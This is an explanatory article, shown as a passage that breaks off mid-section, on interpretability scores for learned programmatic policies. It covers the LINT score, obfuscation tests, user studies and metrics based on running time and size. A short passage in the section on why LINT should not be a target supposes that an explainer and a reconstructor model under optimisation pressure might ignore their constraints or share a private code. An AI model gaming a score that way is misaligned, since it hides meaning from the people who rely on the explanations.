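# Formal guarantees for measures of interpretability of learned programs

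## Learned programs, interpretability scores and kinds of guarantee

A learned program is a program that a search or learning algorithm found, rather than one that a person wrote. Researchers look for such programs mostly because they expect people to be able to read them, and some have proposed scores to measure how readable a given program is. The evidence about these scores comes mostly from experiments, and some of the scores have done badly in them. Whether mathematics can offer firmer support depends on exactly what one wants to prove, and stating that requires some definitions.

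Most of the work comes from reinforcement learning, in which an agent acts in an environment and gradually learns to collect more reward. A policy is a rule that gives the agent's action in each state. For a thermostat, the state is a temperature, and the actions might be to heat, to cool or to do nothing. In deep reinforcement learning, the policy is a neural network that takes numbers describing the state, multiplies and adds them using layers of weights, and outputs an action. Such a network can perform very well even though nobody can tell from its weights what it will do next.

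A programmatic policy is a policy written as a program in a human-readable language, usually a domain-specific language (DSL). A DSL is a small programming language for one kind of task, and its grammar determines which programs a search can find. *Revisiting the Assessment of Programmatic Policy Interpretability*, by Bashir, Bowling and Lelis, gives a tiny example in which every program has the form "if B then C", with two possible conditions for B and two possible commands for C. The language therefore contains four programs, and learning a policy means picking the best of them. Practical languages add nesting, loops and numerical constants, so they contain far too many programs to go through one by one.

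### Why people learn programs

In *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, Verma, Murali and colleagues (2018) gave their method a name that promises interpretability. They first train a neural network on the task, then search for a program whose outputs stay close to the network's. They limit the search with a "sketch", a template that narrows the grammar to the kind of program they expect to work. Their main test was a simulated racing car.

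One of the resulting programs controls the accelerator. It has access to 29 sensors and uses two of them, the car's position on the track and the engine speed. If the car is within 0.001 of the middle of the track, the program steers the engine speed towards 0.44, and otherwise towards 0.40. Apart from that number the two branches are identical. A patient reader can get this much out of three lines of code, which is a lot more than anyone gets out of a weight matrix. It is harder to say what the constant 48.79 does to the ride. (It multiplies the difference between the last two readings of the engine speed.)

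Programs are useful because people can read them and because software tools can check from their text whether they satisfy a given property. Verma and colleagues ran such tools on several properties of their policies. The programs did not drive as well as the networks, but they drove more smoothly and transferred better to new tracks.

People can also edit a program. *Learning to Synthesize Programs as Interpretable and Generalizable Policies* (Trivedi, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) describes a system that learns programs for Karel, a simple robot that moves around a grid and picks up or puts down markers. The programs are written in a language with loops, conditions such as "front is clear" and actions such as "turn left", and the system finds them from rewards alone, without templates. People then edited the learned programs and improved the robot's performance. This is decent evidence of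 interpretability, since someone who improves a program by editing it has probably understood at least part of it. But it covers only those programs and the people who edited them, and claims in the literature are usually much broader.

In their version of the claim, Verma and colleagues wrote that the language and the sketch "characterize what we consider" interpretable. So a program counts as interpretable because it belongs to the language, whatever it looks like.

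### A program can be as opaque as a network

A neural network is also a program, so being a program does not by itself make a model interpretable. Bashir, Bowling and Lelis (2023), in *Assessing the Interpretability of Programmatic Policies with Large Language Models*, point out that one can define a language whose instructions add layers and nodes to a network. Every network is then a program in that language, but it is no easier to read than before.

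The claim can fairly be restricted to human-readable languages, which would exclude that language, but it then depends entirely on whether a language is human-readable, and somebody has to test that. The restriction also doesn't address the other point Bashir and colleagues make in their later preprint, that two programs in the same language can differ in how interpretable they are.

A toy case makes this concrete. Take a thermostat that receives whole temperatures from 0 to 39 degrees, which gives it 40 states. It heats below 18, cools above 24 and otherwise does nothing:

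```
if temp < 18 then heat
else if temp > 24 then cool
else do nothing
```

Now add some branches that can never run:

```
if temp < 18 then
    if temp > 30 then cool else heat
else if temp > 24 then
    if temp < 10 then do nothing else cool
else
    if temp > 24 then heat else do nothing
```

A temperature below 18 is never above 30, so the first inner test always fails, and the other two inner tests fail for similar reasons. This twin picks the same action as the original at all 40 temperatures. Both programs are written in the same language, and presumably everyone would rather read the original. Rewriting a program so that it behaves the same but is harder to read is called obfuscation.

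The thermostat could just as well be a network. Two units are enough, one that switches on below 18 and another that switches on above 24, and with those labels attached the network is about as easy to read as the program. The comparison runs the other way too. Hu, Zhang and Baier (2026), in *DiPRL*, present a learned program for CartPole, a standard exercise in which a cart has to keep a pole upright. It is one line long and gets the maximum score of 500:

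```
if (-0.16 - 0.31*f0 - 2.1*f1 - 6.6*f2 - 2.3*f3 > 0) then Left else Right
```

Here f0 and f1 are the cart's position and velocity, and f2 and f3 are the pole's angle and angular velocity. The line chooses one action when a weighted sum of these inputs is above zero and another when it isn't, which is what a single artificial neuron does. If the line is easy to understand, that is mostly because it is short and its four inputs mean something to people, not because it is written as a program.

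### The human test is still mostly missing

Researchers still don't routinely test whether people understand these programs. In *DiPRL*, Hu and colleagues say it is important to verify whether their programs really are more interpretable, but they leave the study with people to future work. The same three researchers call human-subject studies a valuable future step in *Scheduling That Speaks* (Hu, Zhang and Baier, 2026), a paper on factory scheduling in which learned programs choose between five traditional rules for which job to process next.

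Both papers do contain theorems, and the theorems are about reward. In the scheduling paper the authors prove that the best program of depth $d$ (the number of conditions nested inside each other) falls short of the best possible policy by at most

$$\frac{L_V+L_Q}{1-\gamma}\,c^{d}.$$

The constant $c$ is below 1 and describes how much each condition shrinks the region of states that it splits. $L_V$ and $L_Q$ bound how quickly the value of a state, or of an action in it, changes between neighbouring states, and $\gamma$ is the discount on later rewards. The bound improves as the program gets deeper, but the authors also write that large programs are hard for people to understand, and they cap the depth at 4 in their experiments. Choosing a depth that balances the bound against readability is therefore a matter of judgement.

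The missing test is possible. *ReShap* (2026) includes a study in which participants see the policy and selected states from Atari games, and have to work out by hand which action the agent would take.

The gap exists partly because the field has not agreed on what to measure. Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Research Community in Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, call the lack of definitions and a common paradigm the field's biggest challenge. They note, for example, that there are no good tools for comparing a decision tree with a program, and ask how to measure interpretability without user studies.

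### What a score measures

An interpretability score is a number, computed without asking people, that is supposed to indicate how well people can understand a program. The simplest scores count parts of the program. The thermostat has two tests and its twin has five, so a score that counts tests rates the thermostat as more interpretable. More elaborate scores use language models. In the LINT score of Bashir and colleagues, one model explains a program, a second rebuilds it from the explanation, and the score compares how the two programs behave. Bashir and colleagues still regard user studies as the gold standard.

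A score can also enter the learning process itself. Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, describe the typical set-up as a search for the model $f$ that minimises

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i}\text{Loss}(f,z_i)+C\cdot\text{InterpretabilityPenalty}(f),$$

where the first term is the average error on $n$ data points $z_i$ and the constant $C$ sets how much accuracy one will give up for a lower penalty. They don't think that one penalty fits everything. For tables of data, a model that uses few variables is usually easier to understand. For photographs the same preference would lead to a classifier that looks at a handful of pixels, and nobody would find that enlightening. They doubt that a single best definition of interpretability exists, although others have tried to state one formally, in one case by means of a commuting diagram.

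Simulatability is narrower than interpretability and easier to define. It is how well a person can work out a program's output from its input by reading the program. One can measure it by the number of correct answers or by the time a person needs. Kohler and colleagues describe it in terms of time. A person can simulate the thermostat at 30 degrees in a second or two. The twin takes longer and leaves more room for mistakes. The CartPole line is short, but it isn't especially quick to simulate because it needs four multiplications with decimals.

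An explanation's faithfulness is how accurately it describes what the program computes. Suppose someone explains the thermostat by saying, "It heats when the temperature is below 18 and otherwise does nothing." This explanation is clear but leaves out the cooling, so it is correct at the 25 temperatures from 0 to 24 and wrong at the 15 from 25 to 39. A reader could understand it perfectly and still form a false belief about the machine.

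Real explanations go wrong in less obvious ways. One of the learned scheduling rules picks the job with the most work remaining whenever a weighted sum of five quantities is above zero:

$$1.00+0.79\,LD-0.84\,AM+1.20\,AO-0.84\,JD-1.84\,ST>0.$$

Hu and colleagues explain that the rule makes this choice when many operations are available (high $AO$) and operation times vary little (low $ST$). All five quantities lie between 0 and 1. The explanation holds when $AO=1$ and $ST=0$, because the sum is then at least 0.52 whatever the other three quantities are. But when $AO=0.8$ and $ST=0.2$, which could still be called high and low, the sum drops to about −0.09 if $LD=0$ and both $AM$ and $JD$ are 1, and the program picks a different rule. Real factories may never get into that state, but we can't tell from the explanation alone.

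### Three things a guarantee could cover

People who ask for a "guaranteed" interpretability score may mean quite different things. We separate these meanings below, using names that are not standard in the field.

An estimation guarantee is a proved bound on the gap between a measured score and its true value. Suppose someone rebuilds the thermostat from the faulty explanation and scores the result by action agreement, the share of tested states in which two policies choose the same action. Over all 40 temperatures, the agreement is 25/40, or 62.5%. If the tester has only readings from a cold winter, with none above 24, the measured agreement is 100%. An estimation guarantee limits such errors if the tester samples states as the proof requires. It does not establish whether action agreement is worth measuring, which is in question because the twin agrees with the original in 100% of states.

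A faithfulness guarantee is a proof that an explanation matches the program on a stated set of inputs, or with a stated probability. For the thermostat, one can check all 40 cases, and the faulty explanation fails at 25 degrees. Weaker checks can miss the fault. For explanations written by a language model, the scheduling paper suggests checking that they mention only concepts that occur in the program and get the direction of each influence right. The faulty explanation would pass, because temperature and heating both occur in the program and cold does lead to heating. This kind of check catches invented content but not omissions, such as the missing cooling.

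Mistakes about faithfulness can matter in practice. Courts in the United States use COMPAS, a proprietary formula, to predict whether offenders will reoffend. According to Rudin and colleagues, the news organisation ProPublica built an approximation of COMPAS in which race was an important variable, and wrongly concluded that race was important in COMPAS itself. They add that it remains unclear how COMPAS depends on race, because nobody outside the company can inspect the formula.

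Perfect faithfulness is easy to achieve if nobody has to understand the explanation. The text of a program is a completely faithful explanation of that program, and so is the full list of weights for a network.

People usually hope for a comprehension guarantee, which is a proof, under stated assumptions about the reader, that a high score means the reader understands the program. For example, suppose a program scores better the fewer comparisons a reader has to make in a row in the worst case, and assume the reader can make up to two without error. The thermostat never needs more than two, so this reader predicts all 40 actions correctly. The twin needs three for every temperature from 18 up, so the assumption doesn't guarantee correct predictions there. The proof is trivial, but the assumption is hard to justify because real readers get tired, skip lines and bring expectations about what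 thermostats do.

Empirical validation can show whether a score correlated with understanding for the programs and people in a study, and whether an assumption about readers is realistic. A proof can cover every input or every program in a class, including untested ones, as long as its assumptions hold.

Papers sometimes describe a test in the vocabulary of proof, which makes the two easy to confuse. Under the heading of policy verification, the scheduling paper samples 20,000 state-action pairs from one learned program and plots them in two dimensions. The three rules that the program chooses between form neat clusters. The plot gives information about the sampled pairs but doesn't prove anything about the others.

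## Controlled tests of interpretability scores

The thermostat and its twin are already a small experiment. They behave identically and differ only in the twin's useless tests, so a decent score should rate the twin as less interpretable. Researchers can easily run controlled tests like this on many programs, because they make the less interpretable version themselves and know in advance which program should score worse.

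The LINT score has gone through several such tests. Interpreting the results requires some detail about how the score works.

### How LINT works

Bashir and colleagues assume that a program is interpretable if someone can rebuild it from a plain-language description of what it does. They compute the score using three language models, or three separate sessions with the same one.

The explainer receives the program, a description of its programming language, and a list of constraints, and writes an explanation of how the agent behaves. The constraints require natural language and rule out programming jargon and line-by-line instructions. Without them, the explainer could get a perfect score on a neural network by listing its layers and weights, which another model could copy into a new network that is no easier to understand than the original.

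The prompts contain further restrictions. For Karel, the explainer may not write that the robot "enters into a cycle", because that would reveal a loop. The other test domain is MicroRTS, a small strategy game in which two players gather resources, construct buildings and train units to fight each other. There the explainer must describe the order of priorities, as if talking to a gamer. Both prompts also mention that another language model will have to rewrite the program from the explanation.

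The verifier then checks the explanation for jargon and step-by-step instructions. If it finds any, the explainer tries again. This checks only style, so a false explanation in plain English passes. It lowers the score later only if the rebuilt program acts differently from the original.

The reconstructor gets the explanation and the description of the language, but not the program, and writes a new program. The last step compares how the two programs behave. Write $\pi$ for the original program, $G$ for the language, $C$ for the constraints, $\mathcal{L}_e$ for the explainer and $\mathcal{L}_r$ for the reconstructor. If $B$ is a measure of how similarly two programs behave, the score of a set $\Pi$ of $n$ programs is, in the 2023 paper by Bashir and colleagues,

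$$\text{LINT}(\Pi,B)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{\pi\in\Pi}B\big(\pi,\ \mathcal{L}_r(\mathcal{L}_e(\pi,G,C),G)\big).$$

The score of a single program is the case $n=1$. For $B$ they mostly use action agreement. With $\pi'$ for the rebuilt program and $S_\pi$ for the states that the original meets while it plays, this is

$$\frac{1}{|S_\pi|}\sum_{s\in S_\pi}\mathbf{1}[\pi(s)=\pi'(s)],$$

where the bracket counts 1 if the two actions match and 0 otherwise. Differences in states that the original never visits cost nothing.

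The later preprint adds a return metric, which compares rewards instead of actions:

$$\frac{1}{|S_I|}\sum_{s\in S_I}|R_{\pi,s}-R_{\pi',s}|.$$

$S_I$ is a set of starting states, and $R_{\pi,s}$ is the total reward that $\pi$ collects from $s$. In one Karel task, the robot earns 0.25 points for each corner of the grid it marks. If the original marks all four corners and the rebuilt program marks one, the difference is 0.75. A difference of zero is the best result, whereas zero is the worst score for action agreement.

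Language models give different answers to the same prompt, so both versions of the score use five trials. The 2023 version generates one explanation and five reconstructions, and keeps the best result. The later version takes the mean of five runs. The best of five results can't be lower than their mean and can exceed it by luck alone, so scores from the two versions aren't comparable.

The choice of rule can matter a lot. One Karel program finds its way through a maze by turning right whenever it can. In one run, the reconstructor produced a program with different text but exactly the same behaviour, for an action agreement of 1.0. The mean over five runs was 0.626. Under the 2023 rule, one perfect run would have been enough to call the program perfectly interpretable.

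### Adding useless code

To test the score, Bashir and colleagues obfuscated programs by inserting code that has no effect. One Karel program climbs stairs in a loop that runs while the robot isn't standing on a marker. They inserted an instruction to pick up a marker if there is one, which never applies inside that loop. In MicroRTS, they inserted harvest orders for units that cannot harvest, which the game ignores.

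The tests used two levels of obfuscation. In the later preprint, level 1 adds 10 lines to a MicroRTS policy and level 2 adds 35. For the Karel programs, which are short, level 1 adds 2 to 3 lines and level 2 adds 5 to 6. All the tests used GPT-4. The table gives the average action agreement between each program and its reconstruction.

| Programs | Trials | Original | Level 1 | Level 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
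| 20 learned MicroRTS policies, 2023 paper | best of 5 | 0.945 | 0.866 | 0.732 |
| 10 human-written MicroRTS policies, 2023 paper | best of 5 | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.85 |
| 20 learned MicroRTS policies, later preprint | mean | 0.721 | 0.646 | 0.578 |
| 5 learned Karel policies, later preprint | mean | 0.327 | 0.182 | 0.088 |

The averages fall in every row, as they should. The return metric, the gap in reward, also rises as it should. It grows from 0.880 to 0.951 to 1.031 for MicroRTS and from 0.750 to 1.026 to 1.071 for Karel, although the difference between the two levels of obfuscation isn't statistically significant for Karel.

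In the 2023 paper, Bashir and colleagues compared each learned policy with a different one picked at random from the same set, and the two agreed in 73.3% of states. The explanation of a heavily obfuscated program did about as well, with an agreement of 0.732. Policies from one learning run tend to resemble each other, and much of any MicroRTS match consists of workers collecting resources. This suggests that an agreement of 0.73 does not mean the explanation captured 73% of the policy. Measured by which matches the programs won, drew or lost, the explanation scored lower than the random policy (0.490 against 0.615).

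The explanations of the original programs clearly carried information. When GPT-4 got a description of the map but no explanation, and had to write a policy that would play well, the best of its five attempts reached agreement of only 0.343.

The Karel row is weaker evidence than it looks because its average of 0.327 comes almost entirely from two programs, the stair climber at 0.932 and the maze program at 0.626. The other three scored 0.012, 0.016 and 0.046 before obfuscation. They had little room to fall, so the drop in the average to 0.088 comes almost entirely from the first two.

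An average over 20 programs can also hide how unreliable the score is for a single program. Bashir and colleagues scored two of the MicroRTS policies separately, before and after obfuscation. One policy's score fell from 0.835 to 0.695. The other's fell from 0.754 to 0.712, with margins of error of 0.052 and 0.071, so a tester with only that program couldn't have been confident that its score had changed.

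The test also depends on the added code having no effect on the program's behaviour. Bashir and colleagues state that it has none, but the long MicroRTS snippet, as printed, includes a loop that orders every unit to stand idle. In this language a unit keeps the first order it receives, so the loop should do little harm at the end of a program but could leave the whole army idle if placed at the beginning. If such an addition changed what a policy does, the fall in the score would not reflect readability alone.

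LINT does work better than simply asking GPT-4 to rate the programs' interpretability from 0 to 1. For the same two MicroRTS policies, these direct ratings rose after obfuscation, from 0.390 to 0.640 and from 0.680 to 0.750. LINT, which has the model explain the program and then tests the explanation, gave scores that correctly fell in both cases.

### Programs written to be unreadable

The 2023 paper includes a more extreme test, using C programs for ten small tasks such as computing factorials, sorting and playing tic-tac-toe. For each task, Bashir and colleagues took an ordinary program and a winning entry from the International Obfuscated C Code Contest, a competition to write working code that is as hard to read as possible. They scored a reconstruction by the share of test inputs for which it gave the correct output. Every ordinary program scored 1.0, and every contest entry scored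 0.0.

One task is to list all the ways of choosing some, but not all, of a set of items. GPT-4 explained that the ordinary program goes through the items and decides whether to include each one. Its explanation of the contest entry is neatly organised, but nobody could rebuild the program from it. GPT-4 wrote that this program marks items as "normal" or "greater than normal", without making clear what that means.

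The perfect split came from an easy test. Bashir (2024) notes in her master's thesis, *LINT*, that the programs were either extremely obfuscated or not obfuscated at all. She also describes how this version of the score can fail. A sorting program could be perfectly readable but contain a bug that makes it fail every test. A faithful reconstruction would reproduce the bug and score 0, because the test compares the reconstruction's output with the correct answer, not with the original program's output. Comparing the two programs directly, as action agreement does, avoids this problem.

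### The score also depends on the language model

All these results come from GPT-4. Bashir left testing other language models to future work, and nobody appears to have published a rerun of the obfuscation tests with a model from 2025 or 2026. There are good reasons to expect different results from a newer model.

Suppose the explanation of a program is accurate in 90% of runs, and the reconstructor turns an accurate explanation into a correct program 60% of the time. If a success counts as one and every failure as zero, the average score is 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54. Using a reconstructor that succeeds 95% of the time instead raises the score to about 0.86, even though the program hasn't changed.

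Software researchers use almost the same procedure to grade language models. In round-trip correctness, a method from 2024, a model describes a piece of code and then regenerates it from the description. *Can LLMs Compress (and Decompress)?* (2026) describes the method as an evaluation of the model's ability to do both, and according to *SONAR* (2026), a paper on judging summaries of code, this has been its traditional use. *EVALOOOP* (2025) repeats the loop until the code fails its tests, to find out how robust the model is. Researchers can hold the model fixed and vary the program, as Bashir and colleagues do, or hold the program fixed and vary the model, but a single LINT score always depends on both.

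Models also make translation mistakes that have little to do with how readable the code was, and these mistakes add noise to an interpretability score. *Round-Trip Mutation Testing* (2026) uses them to produce altered versions of programs by translating each program into a description and back. Programmers can then use the altered versions to check whether their tests catch errors.

In *Compact Documentation for Coding Agents*, Arman and Molybog (2026) show how large this effect can be. They had Gemini 3.5 Flash describe eleven files from a Python algebra library and rebuild each file from its description, then ran the original tests. The rebuilt files passed 32% of the tests on average. Four files scored zero in every run, mostly because syntax errors or imports of things that don't exist kept the tests from starting. Two weaker open-weight models scored zero on all the files, which Arman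 and Molybog attribute to invented imports rather than to the descriptions. A tester who used only one of those two models would have concluded that none of this code can be explained.

A stronger model can distort the score in the other direction. Given the padded thermostat, a capable explainer would leave out the dead branches and describe the plain thermostat. Both programs would then score 1.0, although a person reading the padded one still has to work through all its tests. As the explainer gets better at simplifying programs, the score becomes a worse measure of the text people will see.

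There is some evidence that newer models are better at this sort of reasoning. *Evaluating Language Models on Cross-Language Code Functional Equivalence* (2026) examines whether models can tell that two pieces of code give the same output for every input. In 19 of the 81 cases where a model's answer disagreed with the reference answer, OpenAI's o4-mini was wrong about code that both Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Flash judged correctly. We can't infer from this what the LINT scores would be today, but it makes the GPT-4 numbers hard to treat as permanent properties of the programs.

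Memorization could also raise the score independently of the explanation. In her thesis, Bashir gives September 2021 as the end of GPT-4's training data and October 2023 as the date when the LINT paper first appeared. A model trained on later data may have seen the programs and their explanations, and could then rebuild a program partly from memory.

Similar worries apply to interpretability scores for neural networks. Researchers often have one model describe what activates a particular feature of a network, and a second model use that description to predict when the feature will be active. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) finds that choices about this pipeline account for most of the variance in the scores. LINT's scores are probably sensitive to similar choices.

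Bashir and colleagues acknowledge that LINT assumes the knowledge of a language model, which may not match the user's. If GPT-4 knows more about strategy games than a beginner does, a policy can get a high score and still baffle the beginner. If a program relies on something the model handles badly, such as weighted sums of many inputs, the score will understate how well an expert can understand it. They also note that a quick glance and an hour of study can lead to very different levels of understanding.

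### Why LINT shouldn't be a target

Once a score exists, the obvious next step is to have the learning algorithm search for programs that score well on it. Bashir and colleagues warn against this. They compare LINT with BLEU, a standard measure of machine translation, and say that neither should serve as an objective function, at least in LINT's current form. Under pressure to raise the score, the system could disregard the constraints, and the explainer could produce explanations that mean nothing to people but let the reconstructor rebuild the program. (In the extreme case the two models would share a private code, which is a problem for the theory of explainer-reader games.)

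The score can't distinguish between different ways of conveying information. A clear explanation raises it, but so does a list of weights that the verifier wrongly approves. Such lists may stay rare as long as nobody selects for high scores. In the experiments of Bashir and colleagues, all the explanations that the verifier approved did satisfy the constraints. But a search that tries thousands of candidates and keeps the top scorers would tend to find these lists.

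Arman and Molybog did optimise a score of this kind, for a different purpose. They wanted documentation that helps software agents fix bugs, so a technical style was no drawback. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrite the instructions for the model that describes the code, over and over, and kept each new version that raised

$$J=\text{mean fidelity}-0.1\cdot\frac{\bar w}{300},$$

where fidelity is the share of the original tests that the rebuilt code passes and $\bar w$ is the average length of the descriptions in words. An extra 300 words cost as much as a loss of 0.1 in fidelity. On two files that the search hadn't used, mean fidelity rose from 0.5 to 1.0.

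The winning instructions ask for a precise list of all imports, the literal values of constants, and the exact conditions under which the code returns a result or raises an error. Such instructions work well for rebuilding code, but they are close to what LINT's constraints are meant to prevent. Arman and Molybog had no such constraints, so they broke no rules, but their result shows that optimization pressure favors instructions of this kind.

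They also scored documentation by OpenWiki, a tool that describes code for agents and, in their words, writes "clear, readable documentation". On three files, its documentation scored 0.00, 0.67 and 0.00, against 0.73, 1.00 and 0.85 for their own descriptions. For one of the two files that scored zero, OpenWiki had left out a private helper function that the tests import directly. A person who wants to know what the file is for may never need that function. So the rebuild score rewarded completeness, and readable text scored lower.

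Descriptions with better scores helped agents fix bugs only when the agents couldn't read the source file. Without the source, agents passed 8% of the tests with the bug report alone, 21% with the original descriptions and 71% with the optimised ones. With the source, they solved 33 of 58 tasks with the bug report alone and 29 when they also had a short description, a difference that isn't statistically significant. In a smaller comparison on 15 tasks with a stronger model, full-length optimised descriptions cut the number of solved tasks from 9 to 4. The agents were language models, so one can't apply these numbers to people. However, people who study a programmatic policy usually have the source, as the agents did in the tests where the descriptions didn't help.

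### Running time and size

Other scores don't use language models. Kohler and colleagues measured how long a computer takes to work out an action and how many bytes the program occupies for about 40,000 policies. They used both measures as stand-ins for simulatability, reasoning that a policy with fewer steps to carry out and less text to read should be easier for a person to simulate. They obtained the policies by distillation, which means training a small program to copy the actions of a neural network that already performs well.

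Such measurements easily go wrong when the policies come in different forms. Some researchers have argued that decision trees are more interpretable than networks because software can verify them faster, but trees and networks require very different verification software, so the comparison is partly of the software. Inference speed has the same problem, because one policy may run on a graphics card that does many multiplications at once while another applies its rules one at a time on an ordinary processor.

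Kohler and colleagues therefore "unfold" every policy before measuring it, rewriting it in one plain form with each operation spelled out. The CartPole line is already unfolded, since it writes out all four multiplications. A programmer could also write it as a loop that multiplies each input by its weight and adds up the results. The loop would look the same for 400 inputs as for 4, and on fast hardware the extra multiplications would add little running time. Once unfolded, the policy with 400 inputs has a hundred times as many multiplications as the CartPole line, and both measurements reflect the difference. Without unfolding, a huge weighted sum could easily seem simpler than a modest decision tree.

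Averaged over the 40 temperatures, the original thermostat program makes 1.55 comparisons before it chooses an action and its twin makes 2.55, so the twin should be slower as well as longer. If someone added a hundred useless lines to the branch for temperatures that are both below 18 and above 30, the program would never run them, so its size in bytes would increase but its running time would not. Neither measure distinguishes between a reader who spots the contradiction and can skip those lines and one who doesn't and has to read them all.

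Unlike LINT, time and size don't depend on a language model's training, and anyone with the same computer can repeat the measurements. But they rest on a cruder assumption about the reader. A processor multiplies by 6.6 about as easily as it compares two whole numbers, while most people find the multiplication harder. Neither measure accounts for whether the variables have meaningful names, which matters a great deal to someone trying to follow the program.

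### Comparing unrelated programs

The obfuscation tests compare a program with a padded copy of itself. They show whether a score moves in the right direction, at least on average, when one known property changes and the behaviour stays the same. That is a reasonable minimum requirement, and GPT-4's direct ratings did not meet it for either of the MicroRTS policies above.

These tests are easy to pass, however. Counting lines passes every test that adds useless lines, by definition, but it fails badly on the C programs. Bashir and colleagues list three of the ordinary programs, with 18, 11 and 16 lines, and the corresponding contest entries have 9, 6 and 4. By line count, the deliberately unreadable version is more interpretable in all three cases.

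In practice, people mostly want to compare programs that have little in common. For example, two algorithms may find different policies for the same task, one with nested loops and the other with a few weighted sums, and someone must choose which to show users. Tests on padded copies can't settle that choice. If a score passes all such tests, adding ten points to the score of every MicroRTS program, padded or not, produces a new score that also passes, because each program and its copy go up by the same amount. But if the original scores ran from 0 to 1, the new score ranks every MicroRTS program above every Karel program. Showing that this ranking is absurd requires comparing it with how well people understand the different programs.

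## Studies with human readers

Bashir and colleagues compared LINT with human understanding in two user studies, one for Karel and one for MicroRTS. They tested whether people find a program easier to understand when a language model can rebuild it more accurately from a description.

### The LINT user studies

Bashir and colleagues recruited 93 people through the mailing lists of two computing science departments in different countries. In one department, 33 people read five learned Karel programs, each written for a different task. In the other, 60 people read four MicroRTS programs, consisting of two learned programs in their original form and the same two with the heavier padding from the obfuscation tests. Most participants were in their twenties. On a scale from 1 (beginner) to 4 (expert), the Karel group rated their programming experience at 2.68 on average and the MicroRTS group at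 1.78.

The participants first read a tutorial on the game and its language and answered review questions. For each program, they then rated its interpretability from 1 to 5, watched several videos of an agent and picked the video that best matched the program. The table also includes the ratings from 0 to 1 that GPT-4 gave when asked directly.

| Program | LINT score | Average rating by people | Share who chose the right video | GPT-4's direct rating |
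|---|---|---|---|---|
| Karel: StairClimber | 0.932 | 4.250 | 0.750 | 0.820 |
| Karel: Maze | 0.626 | 4.031 | 0.687 | 0.580 |
| Karel: TopOff | 0.046 | 3.093 | 0.312 | 0.720 |
| Karel: Seeder | 0.016 | 2.531 | 0.656 | 0.730 |
| Karel: FourCorners | 0.012 | 2.937 | 0.562 | 0.660 |
| MicroRTS: first policy | 0.754 | 3.904 | 0.555 | 0.390 |
| MicroRTS: first policy, padded | 0.712 | 3.396 | 0.492 | 0.640 |
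| MicroRTS: second policy | 0.835 | 3.904 | 0.587 | 0.680 |
| MicroRTS: second policy, padded | 0.695 | 3.190 | 0.396 | 0.750 |

LINT had correlations of 0.447 with the ratings and 0.204 with the video answers for Karel, and 0.278 and 0.126 for MicroRTS. All four are statistically significant. GPT-4's direct ratings did much worse, with correlations of 0.02 and −0.03 for Karel and −0.16 and −0.07 for MicroRTS. GPT-4 rated the Maze program lowest of the five Karel programs, while people rated it second highest. LINT also did better than these direct ratings in the obfuscation tests.

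The MicroRTS study also checks the obfuscation tests' assumption that useless code makes a program harder to understand. People rated both padded programs significantly lower than the originals. They also chose the right video less often for the padded programs, but those differences aren't statistically significant. Padding therefore made the programs look harder to understand, but it's unclear whether people understood them less.

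### Seeder and Maze

In the Seeder task, the robot has to put a marker in every cell of the grid, and in the Maze task it has to find a marker. The Maze program's LINT score is 0.626, about forty times Seeder's 0.016, and people also rated Maze much higher. Yet 68.7% of participants chose the right video for Maze and 65.6% for Seeder. These percentages match 22 and 21 correct answers out of 32 (one participant's answers seem to be missing), a difference of one correct answer.

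A few participants said they could easily rule out some of the videos for Seeder. Suppose a question about the thermostat offers four videos, three of which show it heating a room that is already hot. Anyone who knows what thermostats are for will pick the fourth without reading the program. If something like this happened with Seeder, its video score is too high and LINT's assessment of the program may have been correct.

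But LINT may also have been too strict. The Seeder program has nested loops, so a small mistake in the rebuilt version could put the robot out of step with the original for the rest of the run. The action agreement would then be close to zero even if the explanation was mostly right, while a person with the same rough idea of the program could still recognise the correct video. The study has only one video question per program, which is too few to determine which account is true.

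People rated TopOff, in which the robot should add a marker on top of each existing one, slightly above Seeder, though not significantly, and its LINT score was also higher. But only 10 of the 32 participants chose the right video for TopOff, fewer than half as many as for Seeder.

### Many readers, few programs

The correlations with the video answers look low partly because people differ. Treating every answer to a Karel video question as a separate data point, for 160 points in total, reproduces the figure of 0.204 from the published averages. The same calculation gives 0.126 for MicroRTS, with 252 points, which implies 63 participants rather than 60. When two people read the same program and only one gets it right, a score that assigns one number to each program can't predict which one will. Even a score exactly equal to each program's share of correct answers would have a correlation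 of only 0.31 with the individual Karel answers and 0.15 with the MicroRTS ones. LINT's correlations are quite high compared with those limits.

However, counting answers in this way also makes the evidence look stronger than it is. The 160 Karel answers cover only five programs, and so only five LINT scores. With another thousand participants, we would know very precisely how well people understand these five programs, but we would still know almost nothing about how well they understand other programs.

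Five Karel programs provide little evidence about LINT. Of the 120 possible rankings, 14 match the ranking by video answers at least as well as LINT's does, so a random ranking would do as well about 12% of the time. Agreement with the ratings is less likely to be luck, since only 5 of the 120 rankings match them at least as well. Even so, LINT scored two of the programs far above the other three, which all scored close to zero, so the study is not much more than one comparison between two groups. In the MicroRTS study, LINT ranked all four programs in the same order as the video answers did, but Bashir and colleagues had deliberately made two of the four worse.

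The studies also can't distinguish LINT from much cruder measures. The two Karel programs with high scores have 5 and 7 lines, the other three have 12 to 14, and padding makes a program longer. Line count has correlations of 0.25 with the Karel video answers and 0.13 with the MicroRTS ones (with the sign reversed, since longer programs did worse), which is at least as good as LINT. To tell the two measures apart, a study would need some short programs that confuse people and some long ones that don't.

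Bashir and colleagues claim only that LINT can distinguish programs when the gap in interpretability is large enough. They say it may fail when the gap is small. For example, it failed to separate FourCorners from Seeder, although people rated FourCorners significantly higher. Bashir and colleagues think that difference may be negligible in practice.

### A larger test on ordinary code

Software engineers have long wanted an automatic measure of how understandable code is, and have tested candidates on many more programs. *Automatically Assessing Code Understandability* (Scalabrino, Bavota and colleagues, 2019) compared 121 metrics with 444 evaluations by 63 people, of whom 13 were professional developers and most of the rest were bachelor's students. Each participant read up to eight methods (named blocks of code that each do one job) from a set of 50 taken from ten popular Java systems,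 and could look things up on the web.

After reading a method, the participant clicked a button to say whether they had understood it. If they said yes, the method disappeared and they had to answer three questions about it. One was about a name in the code, another about what a called method does, and the third about the purpose of an external component.

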